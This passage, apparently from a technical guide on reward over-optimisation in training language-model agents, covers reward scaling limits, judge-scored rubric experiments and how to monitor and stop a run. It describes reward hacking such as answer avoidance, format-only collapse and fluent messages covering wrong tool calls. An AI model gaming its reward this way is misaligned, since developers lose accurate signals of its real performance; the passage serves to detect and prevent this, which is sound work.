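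Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data. If the imitation learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the true improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

So once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, moving the model further brings no more real improvement and risks a decline. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, which allows about 11% more improvement. The formula closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but these experiments selected or reweighted answers instead of training with GRPO.

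The formula applies to reward models trained on comparisons. Token F1 and ROUGE-L aren't trained, so more training examples don't correct their errors. Changing the training method may not help either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a similar decline with DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model.

According to the survey, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Wang and colleagues' critique experiments are consistent with a modest benefit. Their model for predicting rewards stayed accurate during training only if they kept updating it, but a 7B critic's final average benchmark score was only slightly higher with updates (0.555) than without (0.549).

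Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores with all the criteria and with about half of them dropped.

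| Questions | Criteria | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | Half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | Half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, it raised the average score late in the run by 7 points, whereas stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have preserved about 17. That 17 is somewhat too high because the best score in a run is partly luck, but stopping in time would clearly have helped more than dropping criteria.

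### What to monitor and when to stop

The most important measurement is correctness on held-out tasks, using a check that isn't part of the reward. If the reward is token F1, for example, the check should be something else. For the flight agent, it could combine a comparison of the final database with a verdict on the message from a person or a strong judge. This check takes more work than the reward, but running it on only about 200 tasks every 20 to 25 training steps keeps it manageable.

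Other measurements help to explain a change in correctness:

| What to plot | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Each part of the reward | One part rises while another falls | Easy skills such as format often improve first |
| Share of tasks answered | It falls below its level before training | The new tasks include more that have no answer |
| Length of the final answer | It grows but exact match doesn't | The references are long |
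| Calls per task and share repeated | They rise well above the reference calls | The new tasks need more steps |

The first two rows should also reveal three problems that the total reward can hide: answer avoidance, format-only collapse, and fluent messages that make up for wrong tool calls.

The developer should also read some rollouts at every check, starting with the highest-scoring ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average accuracy. If an exploit occurs in 10% of the highest-scoring rollouts, reading 20 of them gives an 88% chance of seeing it. The developer needs to read a random sample too, because Alshehri's status reports mostly earned 0 and would never have appeared among the highest scores.

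A run should stop if the reward keeps rising while held-out correctness, as scored by a stronger judge, falls clearly below its earlier best. A large gap between the two scores isn't enough reason to stop because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a constant generous bias in one judge raises that judge's whole curve but can't make the other's fall. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the agent changes, so a person should confirm the decline on some of the tasks.

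To decide whether a fall is clear, the developer can compare the same tasks at the best checkpoint and now. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. A reasonable threshold is

$$\frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} > 2$$

on two checks in a row. If 26 of 200 tasks went wrong and 10 came right, correctness has fallen by 8 points and the ratio is 16/6, or 2.7. The second check matters because the earlier best was probably a little lucky. If correctness is flat while the reward rises, it is enough to pause and read rollouts, since the agent may be learning something that the held-out tasks don't test.

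Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for rubric rewards that takes fewer resources than an independent check, so it can be run more often. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements during training. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave its highest score.

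After stopping, the developer should return to the checkpoint with the best held-out correctness, fix the reward and resume training from there. The training reward doesn't reliably identify that checkpoint. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training reward peaked at or just before the end, even in the two where the panel's score peaked midway.
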